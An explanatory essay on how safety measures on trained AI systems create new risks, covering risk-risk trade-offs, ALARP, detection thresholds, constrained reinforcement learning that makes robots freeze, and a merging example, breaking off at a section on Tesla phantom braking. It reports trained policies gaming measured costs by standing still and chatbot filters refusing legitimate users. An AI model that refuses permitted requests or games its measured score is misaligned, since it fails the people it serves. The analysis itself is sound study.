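# When safety measures on trained AI systems create new risks, and how to weigh them

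## How reducing one risk can increase another

A measure that reduces one danger can create or increase another. Aspirin, for example, eases a headache but can upset the stomach. Risk analysts call this a risk-risk trade-off and have studied it for decades in medicine, chemical engineering and environmental law. It now also arises in cars that brake by themselves, robots that learn by trial and error, and chatbots that answer health questions.

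A *trained policy* is a rule for choosing actions or answers that a computer system learned from data or by trial and error, where older software would follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. A chatbot is one example, and the software that decides when a driverless car brakes is often another. A *mitigation* is any change that somebody makes to reduce a risk: a filter on a chatbot's answers, say, or a lower bar for emergency braking, or a limit on what a robot may do during training. The *target risk* is the risk that the mitigation is there to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is one that the mitigation creates or increases. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, built a method of policy analysis on comparing the two. The *net risk change* is the result of that comparison, in a single unit of harm such as deaths per year:

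net risk change = ΔTR − ΔCR

Here ΔTR is the fall in the target risk and ΔCR is the total rise in countervailing risks. A positive result means less harm overall.

Airbags are a good example because people have counted both the lives they save and the deaths they cause. Wiener's 1998 article *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" is the medical word for harm caused by treatment) cites US government figures from 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, a net gain of 1,481 lives. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132. But passenger-side airbags killed one child for every five people they saved, while driver-side airbags killed one driver for every 79. The net figures also leave out who was saved and who died. Wiener notes that many of the adults saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt, while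 the children killed had made no choice.

When the target risk is already tiny, an ordinary side effect can outweigh it. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985) describes an American proposal to recall mid-sized General Motors cars so that dealers could inspect an axle part. The economist Lester Lave calculated that, over the car's remaining life, failure of the part posed less than a tenth of the risk of driving a few miles, so the trip to the dealer was more dangerous than the defect. The regulator waited almost two years and then recalled only the cars with axles from one plant, where defects were common.

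### Choosing between imperfect measures

Wiener rejects two popular rules for handling side effects. The first, "do no harm", would have forbidden airbags if taken literally. The second is to ignore side effects and leave them to other agencies, an approach that draws support from the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 defence of "muddling through". This rule fails whenever the increase in countervailing risk (ΔCR) is larger than the reduction in target risk (ΔTR) and no one is monitoring the side effects, and it also fails people whose interests no agency protects.

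A third rule, that a measure must do more good than harm, is necessary but too weak. Suppose measure A prevents ten injuries a year and causes four, while measure B prevents eight and causes one. Both satisfy the rule, but B is better because it prevents a net seven injuries a year, compared with six for A. Someone who looked only at the target risk would pick A. A countervailing risk therefore matters even when it is smaller than the benefit, because it can change which measure is best.

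Often the best response is to redesign the measure. The airbag problem eased when American safety advice and rules put children in the back seat and manufacturers fitted bags that adjust to the occupant. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls this improvement a "risk-superior move" because it reduces both risks together. His lecture slides, *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation* (Wiener, 2014), put self-braking cars on the same list of progress. They belong there, though automatic braking has since produced a countervailing risk.

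This arithmetic assumes that harms can be measured in a common unit, which is not always true. Wiener cites survey work in which people preferred a chance of death by sudden injury to an equal chance of death by cancer, by a factor of about two. Analysis also takes time, during which the target risk continues. He advises analyzing side effects only as far as the likely improvement in the decision justifies the delay.

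Some people reasonably worry that talk of side effects becomes an excuse for doing nothing. Hansen, Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, concluded that such trade-offs are no reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious risks before the proof is complete. But they accepted that decision-makers should always consider trade-offs and try to reduce them. Wiener disagrees with them less than it seems, since he thinks it almost certain that risk regulation has helped more than it has hurt, and he warns that some claimed trade-offs are exaggerated. A countervailing risk is always an increase over some baseline, so a carelessly chosen baseline can exaggerate it. For example, injuries to workers who clean up toxic waste sites count as a countervailing risk only to the extent that they exceed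 the injuries the same workers would have suffered in other jobs.

### Four kinds of trade-off

Graham and Wiener sorted trade-offs by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, sets out the four kinds that result. The examples below come from Wiener's 1998 article and from Whipple.

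| Kind | Type of harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same people | By 1948, smallpox vaccination in England caused more smallpox than the nearly extinct virus did |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | A flame retardant in children's pyjamas protected them from burns and raised a fear of cancer |
| Risk transfer | Same | Other people | Filters at French nuclear plants cut the public's radiation dose and exposed the workers who installed or monitored them |
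| Risk transformation | Different | Other people | A ban on asbestos protects lungs and may cause road deaths, if brake linings get worse |

Analysts compared nine systems for controlling what the French plants released. In eight of them, the workers' added dose was larger than the dose the public avoided, and in two it was 400 times as large. Those eight systems therefore increased total radiation exposure while reducing the public's. Whipple says this does not make them wrong, since workers know about the risk, consent to it and receive pay for it in a way that the public does not.

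These categories are useful mainly for predicting which side effects people will miss. An offset shows up in the same statistics as the target risk, so whoever tracks the target risk will probably notice it. Noticing a substitution requires a second set of statistics on the same people. Transfers and transformations affect other people, whom the decision-maker may have no duty to track and no data on. Esty reports that the book calls this an "omitted voice". For example, a car that brakes for a shadow transfers crash risk to the driver behind, who did not buy the car and whose injuries may never appear in the carmaker's records.

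### The British test: as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law usually requires risks to be reduced until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The person or company legally responsible for this is the *duty holder*, most often an employer or the operator of a plant.

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reproduces the central passage. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. If there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, so that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has met the duty. Parliament wrote the idea into factory law in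 1961, and it now underlies the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million worth of harm fails. Under ALARP it may well be compulsory, because the duty holder is expected to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In HSE's two deliberately easy examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. There is no formula for the cases in between, although inspectors have rough multiples to guide them, and the larger the initial risk, the more the cost may exceed the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross.

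Most ALARP decisions don't require a calculation. Where an industry has recognised good practice, HSE expects the duty holder to follow it or show that something else works at least as well. Where a new technology has no such practice, the duty holder has to go back to first principles and compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, in money if necessary. Trained policies will often require this comparison, since there are few settled standards for how readily a chatbot should refuse or a robot should stop.

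How hard the duty bites depends on the size of the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, uses three bands:

- **Unacceptable.** The risk is too high to tolerate in any but exceptional circumstances, whatever the activity brings in.
- **Tolerable if ALARP.** The activity may go on, provided the duty holder has taken every reasonably practicable measure.
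- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is low enough that the regulator does not normally press for more.

The upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, is stricter for the public than for workers. Every band still carries some risk. HSE states that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still kill someone, and that only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely.

The 1949 wording does not clearly cover risk-risk trade-offs. It weighs a risk against money, time or trouble, and a new danger to somebody else is not obviously any of these. Under current guidance, inspectors should weigh risk transferred to other people against a measure's benefits, within limits. But a duty holder who assesses one hazard at a time can satisfy the test for each without ever adding up the risks.

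### Kletz's objection

In *Looking Beyond ALARP* (2004), the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that efforts to make particular industrial risks as low as reasonably practicable can increase the risks to other people, and sometimes the total risk.

Kletz's best-known example is Flixborough, where an explosion in 1974 killed 28 people, the worst accident in the history of the British chemical industry. The plant made an intermediate for nylon by oxidising cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. When the owners rebuilt it, they switched to a process that started from phenol. Many people cited the change as a move to an inherently safer design, and at Flixborough it was. But phenol is usually made by oxidising another hydrocarbon, cumene, and Kletz judged that process at least as hazardous as the one replaced at Flixborough. Because the phenol was made at a different site, he wrote that the hazard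 was "merely exported". Graham and Wiener would call this a risk transfer, and an assessment limited to the Flixborough site would have shown only the benefit. Kletz offers no casualty estimate for the phenol plants, so the example shows only that the overall improvement was smaller than the local one, not that the total risk increased.

In the second example, ICI was sending a chemical intermediate, dissolved in water, 200 miles by road. Sending it in concentrated form would cut the transport cost by 80 per cent, but the concentrate was corrosive and might injure or kill someone if a tanker overturned and split. Some of Kletz's colleagues argued that a responsible company should keep moving the dilute solution, because the extra cost was still reasonably practicable. Using national averages, Kletz calculated that switching to the concentrate would prevent one ordinary road death every twelve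 years, because it would require fewer tanker journeys.

The comparison is lopsided because ordinary crashes are much more common than chemical ones. About 3,500 people a year were dying on British roads, and fewer than one a year, on average, from the contents of a tanker carrying chemicals or petrol. Kletz's paper does not give a figure for the deaths the corrosive load might cause, but they would have to reach one in twelve years, or about 0.08 a year, to cancel the gain. That would be more than a twelfth of the deaths from all tanker spills in the country, which is hard to believe for one company's traffic on one route, even with a corrosive liquid.

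ICI sent the concentrate. Kletz admits that, strictly, the company had not done everything reasonably practicable to prevent injury from a spill by doing so. If ICI had applied ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to the spill risk alone, it would have chosen the option that would probably have killed more people.

Kletz wanted engineers to keep using ALARP but also to ask whether a measure brings a net gain or loss in safety. He did not expect the answer always to be a loss. For example, companies inspect rural pipelines by helicopter, which puts the inspectors at risk, but one calculation found that the flights still brought a net gain in safety.

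### Thresholds and rare hazards

Many mitigations for trained policies work by changing the *decision threshold*, the level of suspicion at which a system acts by braking, refusing or stopping. A braking system estimates how likely it is that an object ahead is a real obstacle, and a chatbot's filter estimates how likely it is that a message is dangerous. Each acts when its estimate reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses, which are real hazards the system fails to respond to, but increases false alarms. If the detector and its information stay the same, changing the threshold can't reduce both misses and false alarms.

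How bad the exchange is depends on the base rate, meaning how common real hazards are among all the situations the system judges. Take a car that assesses a million situations, of which 100 are real hazards. Suppose its detector is good: it reacts to 95 per cent of real hazards and wrongly reacts to only 1 per cent of harmless situations. It will brake correctly 95 times. It will also brake wrongly in 1 per cent of the other 999,900 situations, which is 9,999 times. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The general formula is

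share of alarms that are real = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s the share of real hazards that the detector catches and f the share of harmless situations in which it gives a false alarm. When b is very small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is smaller still. For even half the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could react wrongly to only about one harmless situation in 10,500.

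Now suppose an engineer lowers the threshold to reduce the five misses. The detector then catches 99 per cent of hazards and gives false alarms in 3 per cent of harmless situations.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards caught, out of 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Real hazards missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 106 | about 1 in 304 |

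The lower threshold catches four more hazards but raises 19,998 more false alarms. This reduces overall risk only if an average missed hazard does more than about 5,000 times the harm of an average false alarm, which it may. The lower threshold is clearly right if a miss would kill a pedestrian and a false alarm means braking lightly on an empty road. It may be clearly wrong if false alarms mean braking hard in front of a lorry on a motorway. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to choose between the thresholds, and neither is the fact that most alarms are false, since that is true at both.

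The right threshold for a detector can also depend on where it is used. Pedestrians step into city streets far more often than onto motorways, so a threshold that suits city streets may be a poor choice for motorways.

### What is different about trained policies

The problems described so far also arise outside machine learning, as with the thresholds of smoke detectors and the side effects of chemical plants. Trained policies make them harder in two ways.

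A safety measure on a trained system can change its behavior in many situations at once, whereas a guard on a lathe affects only that lathe. Lowering the threshold for automatic braking changes how a car responds to shadows, bridges, parked vans and people, on every road and in every car that receives the update. Similarly, a stricter chatbot filter will tend to stop a poisoner, a nurse and a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, because all three may ask about a lethal dose in nearly the same words. Engineers don't decide case by case what should happen in each situation, so they have to test the system to find out what changed, but a test set designed around the target risk will contain few of the situations where the measure increases another risk.

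The other is that training fits the policy to whatever its designers measure. A robot that loses points only for collisions can get a perfect score by standing still, even where stopping is dangerous, such as on a level crossing. Some kinds of robot training use a cost budget, a limit on average measured harm, and harm that nobody measures doesn't count towards it. People adapt to safety measures too. Whipple collects several cases, such as dams that encouraged people to settle on flood plains, and an apparent link between child-resistant medicine caps and more accidental poisonings, perhaps because parents grew careless. The evidence about people is mostly correlational, and researchers dispute some of the best-known findings. The mechanism is less doubtful for a trained policy, because training consists of adjusting behaviour to improve a measured score. Once the policy is in use, the people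 around it adapt as well, so both effects can occur together.

Software has an advantage over lathes and dams because engineers can compare the old and new versions of a policy before release. They can run both on the same recorded drives or stored questions and count how many decisions differ. For a braking system, this shows how many extra false alarms the new version produces. It gives only a weak idea of how many crashes those false alarms would cause, because the driver behind in the recording never had to react to them.

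## Robots trained under very strict safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores each step with a reward for progress on the task, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more common. To make the robot safer, engineers can add a second score, called the cost, which measures harm such as collisions, and set a limit on it. Tightening the limit usually reduces the harm that the cost measures. In several experiments, it has also produced robots that hardly move, which makes them useless and, in some places, dangerous.

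### Rewards, costs and the budget

The usual mathematical model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each time step t the robot is in some state (its position, its speed, the objects around it). It takes an action and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. It collects a reward r_t and a cost c_t. For any policy π, engineers add these up over an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, and average over many episodes:

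J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c_t ]

E stands for the average, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count a little less. Training then tries to solve this problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The number d is the *cost budget*, which most papers call the cost limit. Since J_c is an average, any budget above zero permits some harm. If a collision costs 1, a budget of 0.1 allows roughly one collision in ten episodes.

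Many training methods fold the two scores into one, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, works like a fine for each unit of cost above the budget. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current fine and adjusting the fine. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the usual adjustment, which amounts to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

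where η is a small step size. The fine goes up while the policy is over budget and comes down while it is under.

### Why a tight budget drowns out everything else

A tighter budget needs a higher fine. To see why, take a tight budget and a loose one. Suppose that training ends with policy π1 and multiplier λ1 under the tight budget, and with π2 and λ2 under the loose one. Each policy must be the best available at its own fine, so

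J_r(π1) − λ1 J_c(π1) ≥ J_r(π2) − λ1 J_c(π2)

J_r(π2) − λ2 J_c(π2) ≥ J_r(π1) − λ2 J_c(π1)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the rewards leaves

(λ1 − λ2)(J_c(π2) − J_c(π1)) ≥ 0

If the policy trained on the tight budget actually incurs less cost, the second bracket is positive, so λ1 is at least as large as λ2. In most tasks λ1 will be larger, because the ways of avoiding harm that sacrifice little reward run out first.

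If no policy can meet the budget, the fine grows without limit as training continues. Suppose the lowest achievable average cost, c_min, is greater than d. Every adjustment then adds at least η(c_min − d) to λ, so after k adjustments λ has grown by at least kη(c_min − d). A budget of exactly zero has a similar effect even when some policy could meet it. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier can then only rise. Costs are never negative, so the policy can never be under budget, and each collision during training raises the fine permanently.

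Dividing the Lagrangian by 1 + λ does not change which policy is best, and it gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the measured cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The two count equally at λ = 1, but at λ = 99 the reward has 1 per cent of the weight. As λ grows further, training comes to depend on measured cost alone.

A harm that neither the reward nor the cost measures has no weight at any value of λ. Strict limits still make it worse, because the reward often protects people by accident. For example, rewarding a car for making progress gives it a reason to keep moving, which also protects the driver behind it. Stricter limits reduce the reward's relative weight and so weaken that protection. They also weaken any small penalty for blocking traffic that engineers have put in the reward instead of the cost. Meanwhile, standing still is often the easiest way to keep measured cost low.

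### The hand that stopped moving

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated robot hand. In the task, AdroitHandPen, the hand must control 24 joint movements to turn a pen to a randomly chosen angle. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1, and the hand cannot pick it up again, so the total cost of an episode is at most 1. The budget is therefore roughly the share of episodes in which the hand may drop the pen.

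They trained the hand with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. At each step, CPO looks for the highest-reward policy that is close to the current one and has an estimated cost within the budget. If no such policy exists, it takes a recovery step, which cuts cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. CPO doesn't adjust a fine in the way described above, but Mani and colleagues say that lowering its budget is essentially equivalent to penalising failures more heavily.

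With a smaller budget for drops, the robot hand dropped the pen less often and behaved more conservatively. At a budget of 0.01, or about one drop in a hundred episodes, it learned nothing about the task and ended up not moving at all.

Their explanation is *primacy bias*, in which a learning system's earliest experience shapes it too strongly. An untrained hand drops the pen constantly. Under a strict budget, those early drops bring heavy penalties, and the policy learns to treat nearly every movement as risky. It then stops trying movements, so it never gathers the data that would correct the mistake.

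The experimenters could watch this happen in a simpler experiment using Island Navigation, a small grid world where a simulated agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The learning algorithm estimates how much reward will follow from each move in each square. After some early drownings, its estimates were low everywhere, even well inland. The agent shuttled between two or three squares near the start, since the game had no action for standing still. When the experimenters added each square's distance from the water to the agent's input, the estimates separated safe squares from risky ones and the agent learned to reach the goal.

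An obvious cure for primacy bias is to reset the learner now and then so that it starts afresh. In the grid world this caused significantly more drownings and little improvement in the results. Mani and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict, from any state, how many steps remain before something unsafe happens. It outputs a probability for each range of steps and learns from the robot's recent experience under many versions of the policy. The prediction becomes part of what the policy observes, much like the distance to the water. These are the results for CPO on the hand and on a simulated driving task:

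| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with the safety prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdroitHandPen | Average reward at the end | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| AdroitHandPen | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| SafeMetaDrive | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
| SafeMetaDrive | Total collision cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |

Both columns show higher reward and less harm, which Wiener calls a risk-superior move. But the gains are uneven. The 47 per cent driving success rate has a standard deviation of 34 points across five training runs. The results for the hand come from a budget of 0.1, ten times looser than the one at which the hand froze, because the policies learned nothing with a budget of zero. In a separate comparison over a range of settings, the safety prediction became more valuable as safety received more priority.

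### Why training at zero cost stalls

Wagner and colleagues give a different explanation, which does not depend on bad early data. In their example, a robot first decides whether to go through a door. If it goes in, it chooses between a safe action that earns a reward and a harmful action that incurs a cost. The best policy is to go in and always act safely, which earns the full reward at zero cost.

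If CPO starts from a policy that goes in half the time and sometimes does harm once inside, the policy exceeds the limit of zero expected harm, so CPO takes a recovery step. It can reduce expected harm by acting more safely inside or by going in less often. Going in more often would increase expected harm as long as the chance of a harmful action inside is above zero, and that chance never reaches exactly zero because the size of each change is limited. CPO will therefore never increase the chance of going in, and the policy can never earn more than half of the available reward, even if every calculation is exact.

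Better information therefore can't fully fix freezing, because freezing has at least two causes. Early failures distort what the policy learns about risk, and the recovery rule discards opportunities that would become safe with practice. The AdroitHandPen result could involve both, since that experiment used CPO with a budget the hand could not meet early in training.

SB-TRPO, the alternative that Wagner and colleagues propose, has no recovery step. It calculates the largest cost reduction that a single small change to the policy could achieve, but requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75 per cent in their main tests, which leaves room to increase reward. They prove that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the idealised version still reaches the lowest possible cost and, among the policies with that cost, the highest reward.

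They compared it with ten existing methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot exercises, with the budget set to zero. They then raised the budget to 15 for four of those methods. The table shows CPO at both budgets on four of the tasks. The first number in each cell is "safe reward", the average reward when any episode with a violation counts as zero. The second is the share of episodes with no violation.

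| Task | CPO, budget 0 | CPO, budget 15 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive in circles inside a boundary | 0.96, 99% | 8.3, 54% | 7.5, 99% |
| Push a box past hazards | −1.2, 77% | 0.24, 61% | 0.33, 79% |
| Reach a goal past hazards | −1.3, 86% | 0.29, 69% | 1.6, 68% |
| Swim under a speed limit | −3.8, 99% | 0.001, 0.1% | 48, 98% |

A negative reward means roughly that the robot moved away from where it should have gone. Videos of the trained robots are consistent with the rewards. Under CPO, the car meant to circle rolled back and forth near the centre, a car meant to reach a goal stayed away from the task area, and the swimmer sometimes went backwards or stayed in place.

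Raising the budget to 15 got the robots to do their tasks but made them less safe. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the older methods became much less safe without earning much more reward. That is true of two of the methods on the circling task, but CPO earned more than eight times as much reward there as before. The swimmer was the worst case, exceeding the speed limit in 99.9 per cent of episodes, which it could do within a budget that allows about 15 units of violation per episode.

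The useful budget for violations differs from task to task. Wagner and colleagues found that learning needed a violation level of around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 for pushing the box with the simplest robot, and well below 1 for circling or keeping to a speed limit. Setting the budget d to zero on principle may therefore produce a robot that does nothing, while copying a standard figure may produce one that breaks the rule every time.

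Setting the budget to zero did not prevent all violations either. On the goal-reaching task, CPO still had an average cost of 9.3 and committed at least one violation in 14 per cent of episodes. SB-TRPO earned more reward than CPO, which achieved almost nothing on this task, but it also committed more violations, with an average cost of 18. Circling was the only one of the seven tasks on which SB-TRPO had both a higher reward and a lower average cost than CPO (0.28 against 0.98).

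### Newer methods

Liu and colleagues trace some of the trouble to the penalty for exceeding the safety limit. When the policy comes within the limit, the penalty falls, the reward regains influence, and the policy may drift back over the limit. Their remedy, SGPC, tries a few dozen small random changes to the robot's chosen action during training, picks a nearby action with a lower predicted cost, and pulls the policy towards it. This pull does not weaken when the policy comes within the limit.

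The experiments compared safety budgets of 25, 15 and 5. On a task in which a two-legged robot walks under a speed limit, a standard Lagrangian method earned a reward of 921 at a budget of 25 and 578 at a budget of 5. Its average cost at the tighter budget was 10.4, about twice what was allowed. With SGPC added, the same method earned 2,831 and 2,601 at those budgets, with costs of 1.5 and 0.08. Tightening the budget from 25 to 5 reduced the reward with SGPC by 8 per cent on this task and by 27 per cent on a navigation task.

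A tighter budget can increase the harm it is meant to limit, as happened with one of the comparison methods. On a hopping task, a Lagrangian method called TD3-Lag had an average cost of about 7 with a budget of 15, but 390 with a budget of 5. Its average cost was 73 with a budget of 25, so the method was unstable on this task at more than one setting, and five training runs are too few to establish a trend. Still, an engineer who tightened the budget without measuring the result would have been badly wrong about its effect.

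Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy and improves on it. The robot explores with a new policy while a program adds the safety penalties so far to a pessimistic estimate of those still to come if the cautious policy takes over. When the sum reaches a set limit, the program switches to the cautious policy. The robot also practises in a learned simulation, where an attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have stepped in. This teaches the new policy to avoid situations that trigger a switch whenever it can safely earn more reward by doing so. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the robot stays within the limit throughout learning with high probability and eventually reaches the best policy. They tested the method in simulation and on real hardware.

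SOOPER addresses useless caution by treating the cautious policy as a starting point. But its guarantee covers only measured cost, and it assumes that engineers already have a cautious policy that meets the budget. Driverless taxis, for example, sometimes stop when something goes wrong. If the cautious policy does the same and the measured cost leaves out the harm that stopping causes, the stop will count as safe under the guarantee.

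Engineers may also want to change the budget after training. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained several policies on recorded data, from one that only pursues reward to one that only avoids unsafe behavior. At each step, their program discards the actions likely to exceed the current budget and takes the most rewarding of the rest. The main version stayed within its limits on 34 of 38 tasks. Engineers can use such a system to try a range of budgets without retraining, and record how much the robot gets done and what else goes wrong under each one.

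### When standing still is dangerous

A robot hand that never moves is a failed product but harms nobody, whereas a car that stops on a slip road, the short lane where drivers speed up to join a motorway, may be hit from behind. The training methods above treat these two cases alike unless the cost function scores them differently. Some driving rules even require the car to stop. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which adapts a set of formal safety rules to motorway merging, requires a car to stop completely before the side lane ends if it keeps finding too little space to merge. This protects the cars on the motorway but leaves a stationary vehicle where the driver behind expects to accelerate.

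Roboticists have studied unwanted stopping for years as the *freezing robot problem*, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. They say a robot freezes when its surroundings become so complex that its planner "decides that all forward paths are unsafe" (quoted in Sun, Trautman and Murphey, *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, 2024). The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

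A robot can freeze even if it was never trained under a cost budget. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person will walk, and its predictions grow less certain the further ahead they reach. If it avoids everywhere each person might be, it soon has no gap to move through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from Trautman's work that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not solve the problem. People make room for one another, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed will find no route through a crowd that would have parted. According to *L2B* (2020), policies trained by reinforcement learning can freeze too, and the paper's own robot clears a path by addressing the pedestrians around it.

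Freezing can also be partial. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's performance became three times worse at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, before the robot stopped completely. They count a driverless car creeping across a junction as the same kind of failure, and attribute both to robots misjudging how willing people are to make room.

The largest test of how freezing affects safety took place in a university cafeteria. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) completed 488 runs in which a robot crossed six metres of lunchtime crowd, controlled by one of four kinds of planner or by a human operator. The robot was about the size of a human torso and wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. An operator stopped it whenever it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision,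 and any run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

A robot planner that predicted people's paths but not their cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, compared with 19 per cent of 108 runs for one that allowed for cooperation. Trautman and colleagues attribute the difference to the first planner freezing. It had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The second planner took the robot into the crowd, and people moved aside.

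This is the closest evidence here that avoiding one hazard can raise the risk of collision, but it is indirect. The planners differed in how they modelled people, and nobody varied a safety limit while holding the rest constant. The unsafe runs were near misses that an operator cut short. A third planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, had no unsafe runs. It stopped making progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre, but a stopped robot in a cafeteria poses little danger because people walk slowly and can go round it.

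On the road, the recent evidence I would expect to matter most concerns merging, and it points partly the other way.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested planners, over 20 runs each, for a simulated car that had to join a lane in front of or behind an approaching vehicle that might not give way. Three planners collided in 15 to 25 per cent of runs because they were too optimistic about the other driver. A fourth consistently overestimated the risk and drove conservatively, but still could not reliably predict how the encounter would turn out. The paper's proposed planner had no collisions, and it waited when the other car did not yield.

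None of these experiments measured whether rear-end crashes increased when a safety limit was tightened, so there is little direct evidence that strict training makes vehicles more dangerous. The mechanism is plausible, and how much it matters depends on how often stopped vehicles get hit.

### A merging example

Invented numbers can show how the arithmetic works. Suppose a company trains a car to merge onto a motorway, and the cost counts only forward crashes, in which the car hits something ahead or moves into another vehicle's path. The car can always avoid a doubtful merge by stopping on the slip road. For every 1,000 stops, one driver behind fails to react in time and hits it. The company tries three budgets, and the results per 10,000 merges are as follows:

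| Budget for forward crashes | Stops | Forward crashes | Rear-end crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Going from 1.0 to 0.5 prevents 0.5 forward crashes and adds 0.3 rear-end crashes, which means 0.2 fewer crashes overall. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 prevents another 0.4 forward crashes but adds 2.5 rear-end crashes, which means 2.1 more overall. By the company's own measure, both changes are improvements and the third policy is ten times as safe as the first, although it has more than two and a half times as many crashes.

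The example also shows how the multiplier rises as the limit tightens. Suppose the car earns one point for each merge it completes without stopping. The first tightening loses 300 points and prevents half a forward crash, which is 600 points per crash prevented. The second loses 2,500 points and prevents 0.4 of a crash, or 6,250 points per crash prevented. The fine λ has to rise about tenfold for training to produce the second reduction. Since one stop in 1,000 causes a crash, tightening reduces total crashes only while it adds fewer than 1,000 stops for each forward crash it prevents.

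The middle budget is the best choice even if the estimated rear-end crash rate is quite far off. It gives the fewest crashes as long as between one in 600 and one in 6,250 stops leads to a rear-end crash. If rear-end crashes are rarer, the strictest budget is best, and if they are more common, the loosest is. The best choice also depends on severity. If a rear-end crash did less than 16 per cent of the harm of a forward one, the strictest budget would be best even at one rear-end crash per 1,000 stops. Real rates and injuries come up again in the discussion of the American rule on automatic emergency braking.

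If the company counts both kinds of crash in the cost, the three policies have costs of 1.2, 1.0 and 3.1, and the one with 3,000 stops goes from the safest to the most dangerous. The company also has to choose a new budget, because the old ones covered only one kind of crash. With a combined budget of 1.0, only the policy with 500 stops qualifies. With a budget of 1.2, the policy with 200 stops also qualifies, and training would select it because it completes more merges.

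None of the three policies can meet a combined budget of 0.1, so λ would again grow without bound. But a very large λ now favours the policy with the fewest crashes of both kinds combined, which is the one with 500 stops, so an impossible budget no longer rewards the car for stopping 3,000 times. Training could still stall for the reasons that Mani and Wagner and their colleagues describe. Getting well below one crash would take a real improvement, such as better prediction of gaps or a safer place to stop.

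Rear-end crashes are also rare enough to be hard to learn from. At 200 stops per 10,000 merges, the car would have one rear-end crash about every 50,000 merges. The company could instead count each stop as 0.001 of a crash, which gives the same total on average and provides a training signal at every stop. It could raise this value when another vehicle is close behind and lower it when the road is empty. Or it could set a separate limit for each kind of crash, with its own multiplier, if it did not want to trade the safety of the driver behind against that of the car's passengers.

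All of this depends on realistic traffic in the simulator. If every simulated driver behind the car brakes in time, rear-end crashes never happen, however often the car stops, so adding them to the cost changes nothing.

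## Phantom braking in Tesla cars, 2021 to 2026

The merging example used invented figures for crashes from behind, but there are real figures for phantom braking, which is automatic braking with no real obstacle. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Tesla cars sent about 25,900 reports of it to the company or to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. NHTSA investigated for four years, found no crashes and closed the case without requiring Tesla to do anything. A similar investigation of Honda recorded 47 crashes.

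### How a car comes to brake for nothing

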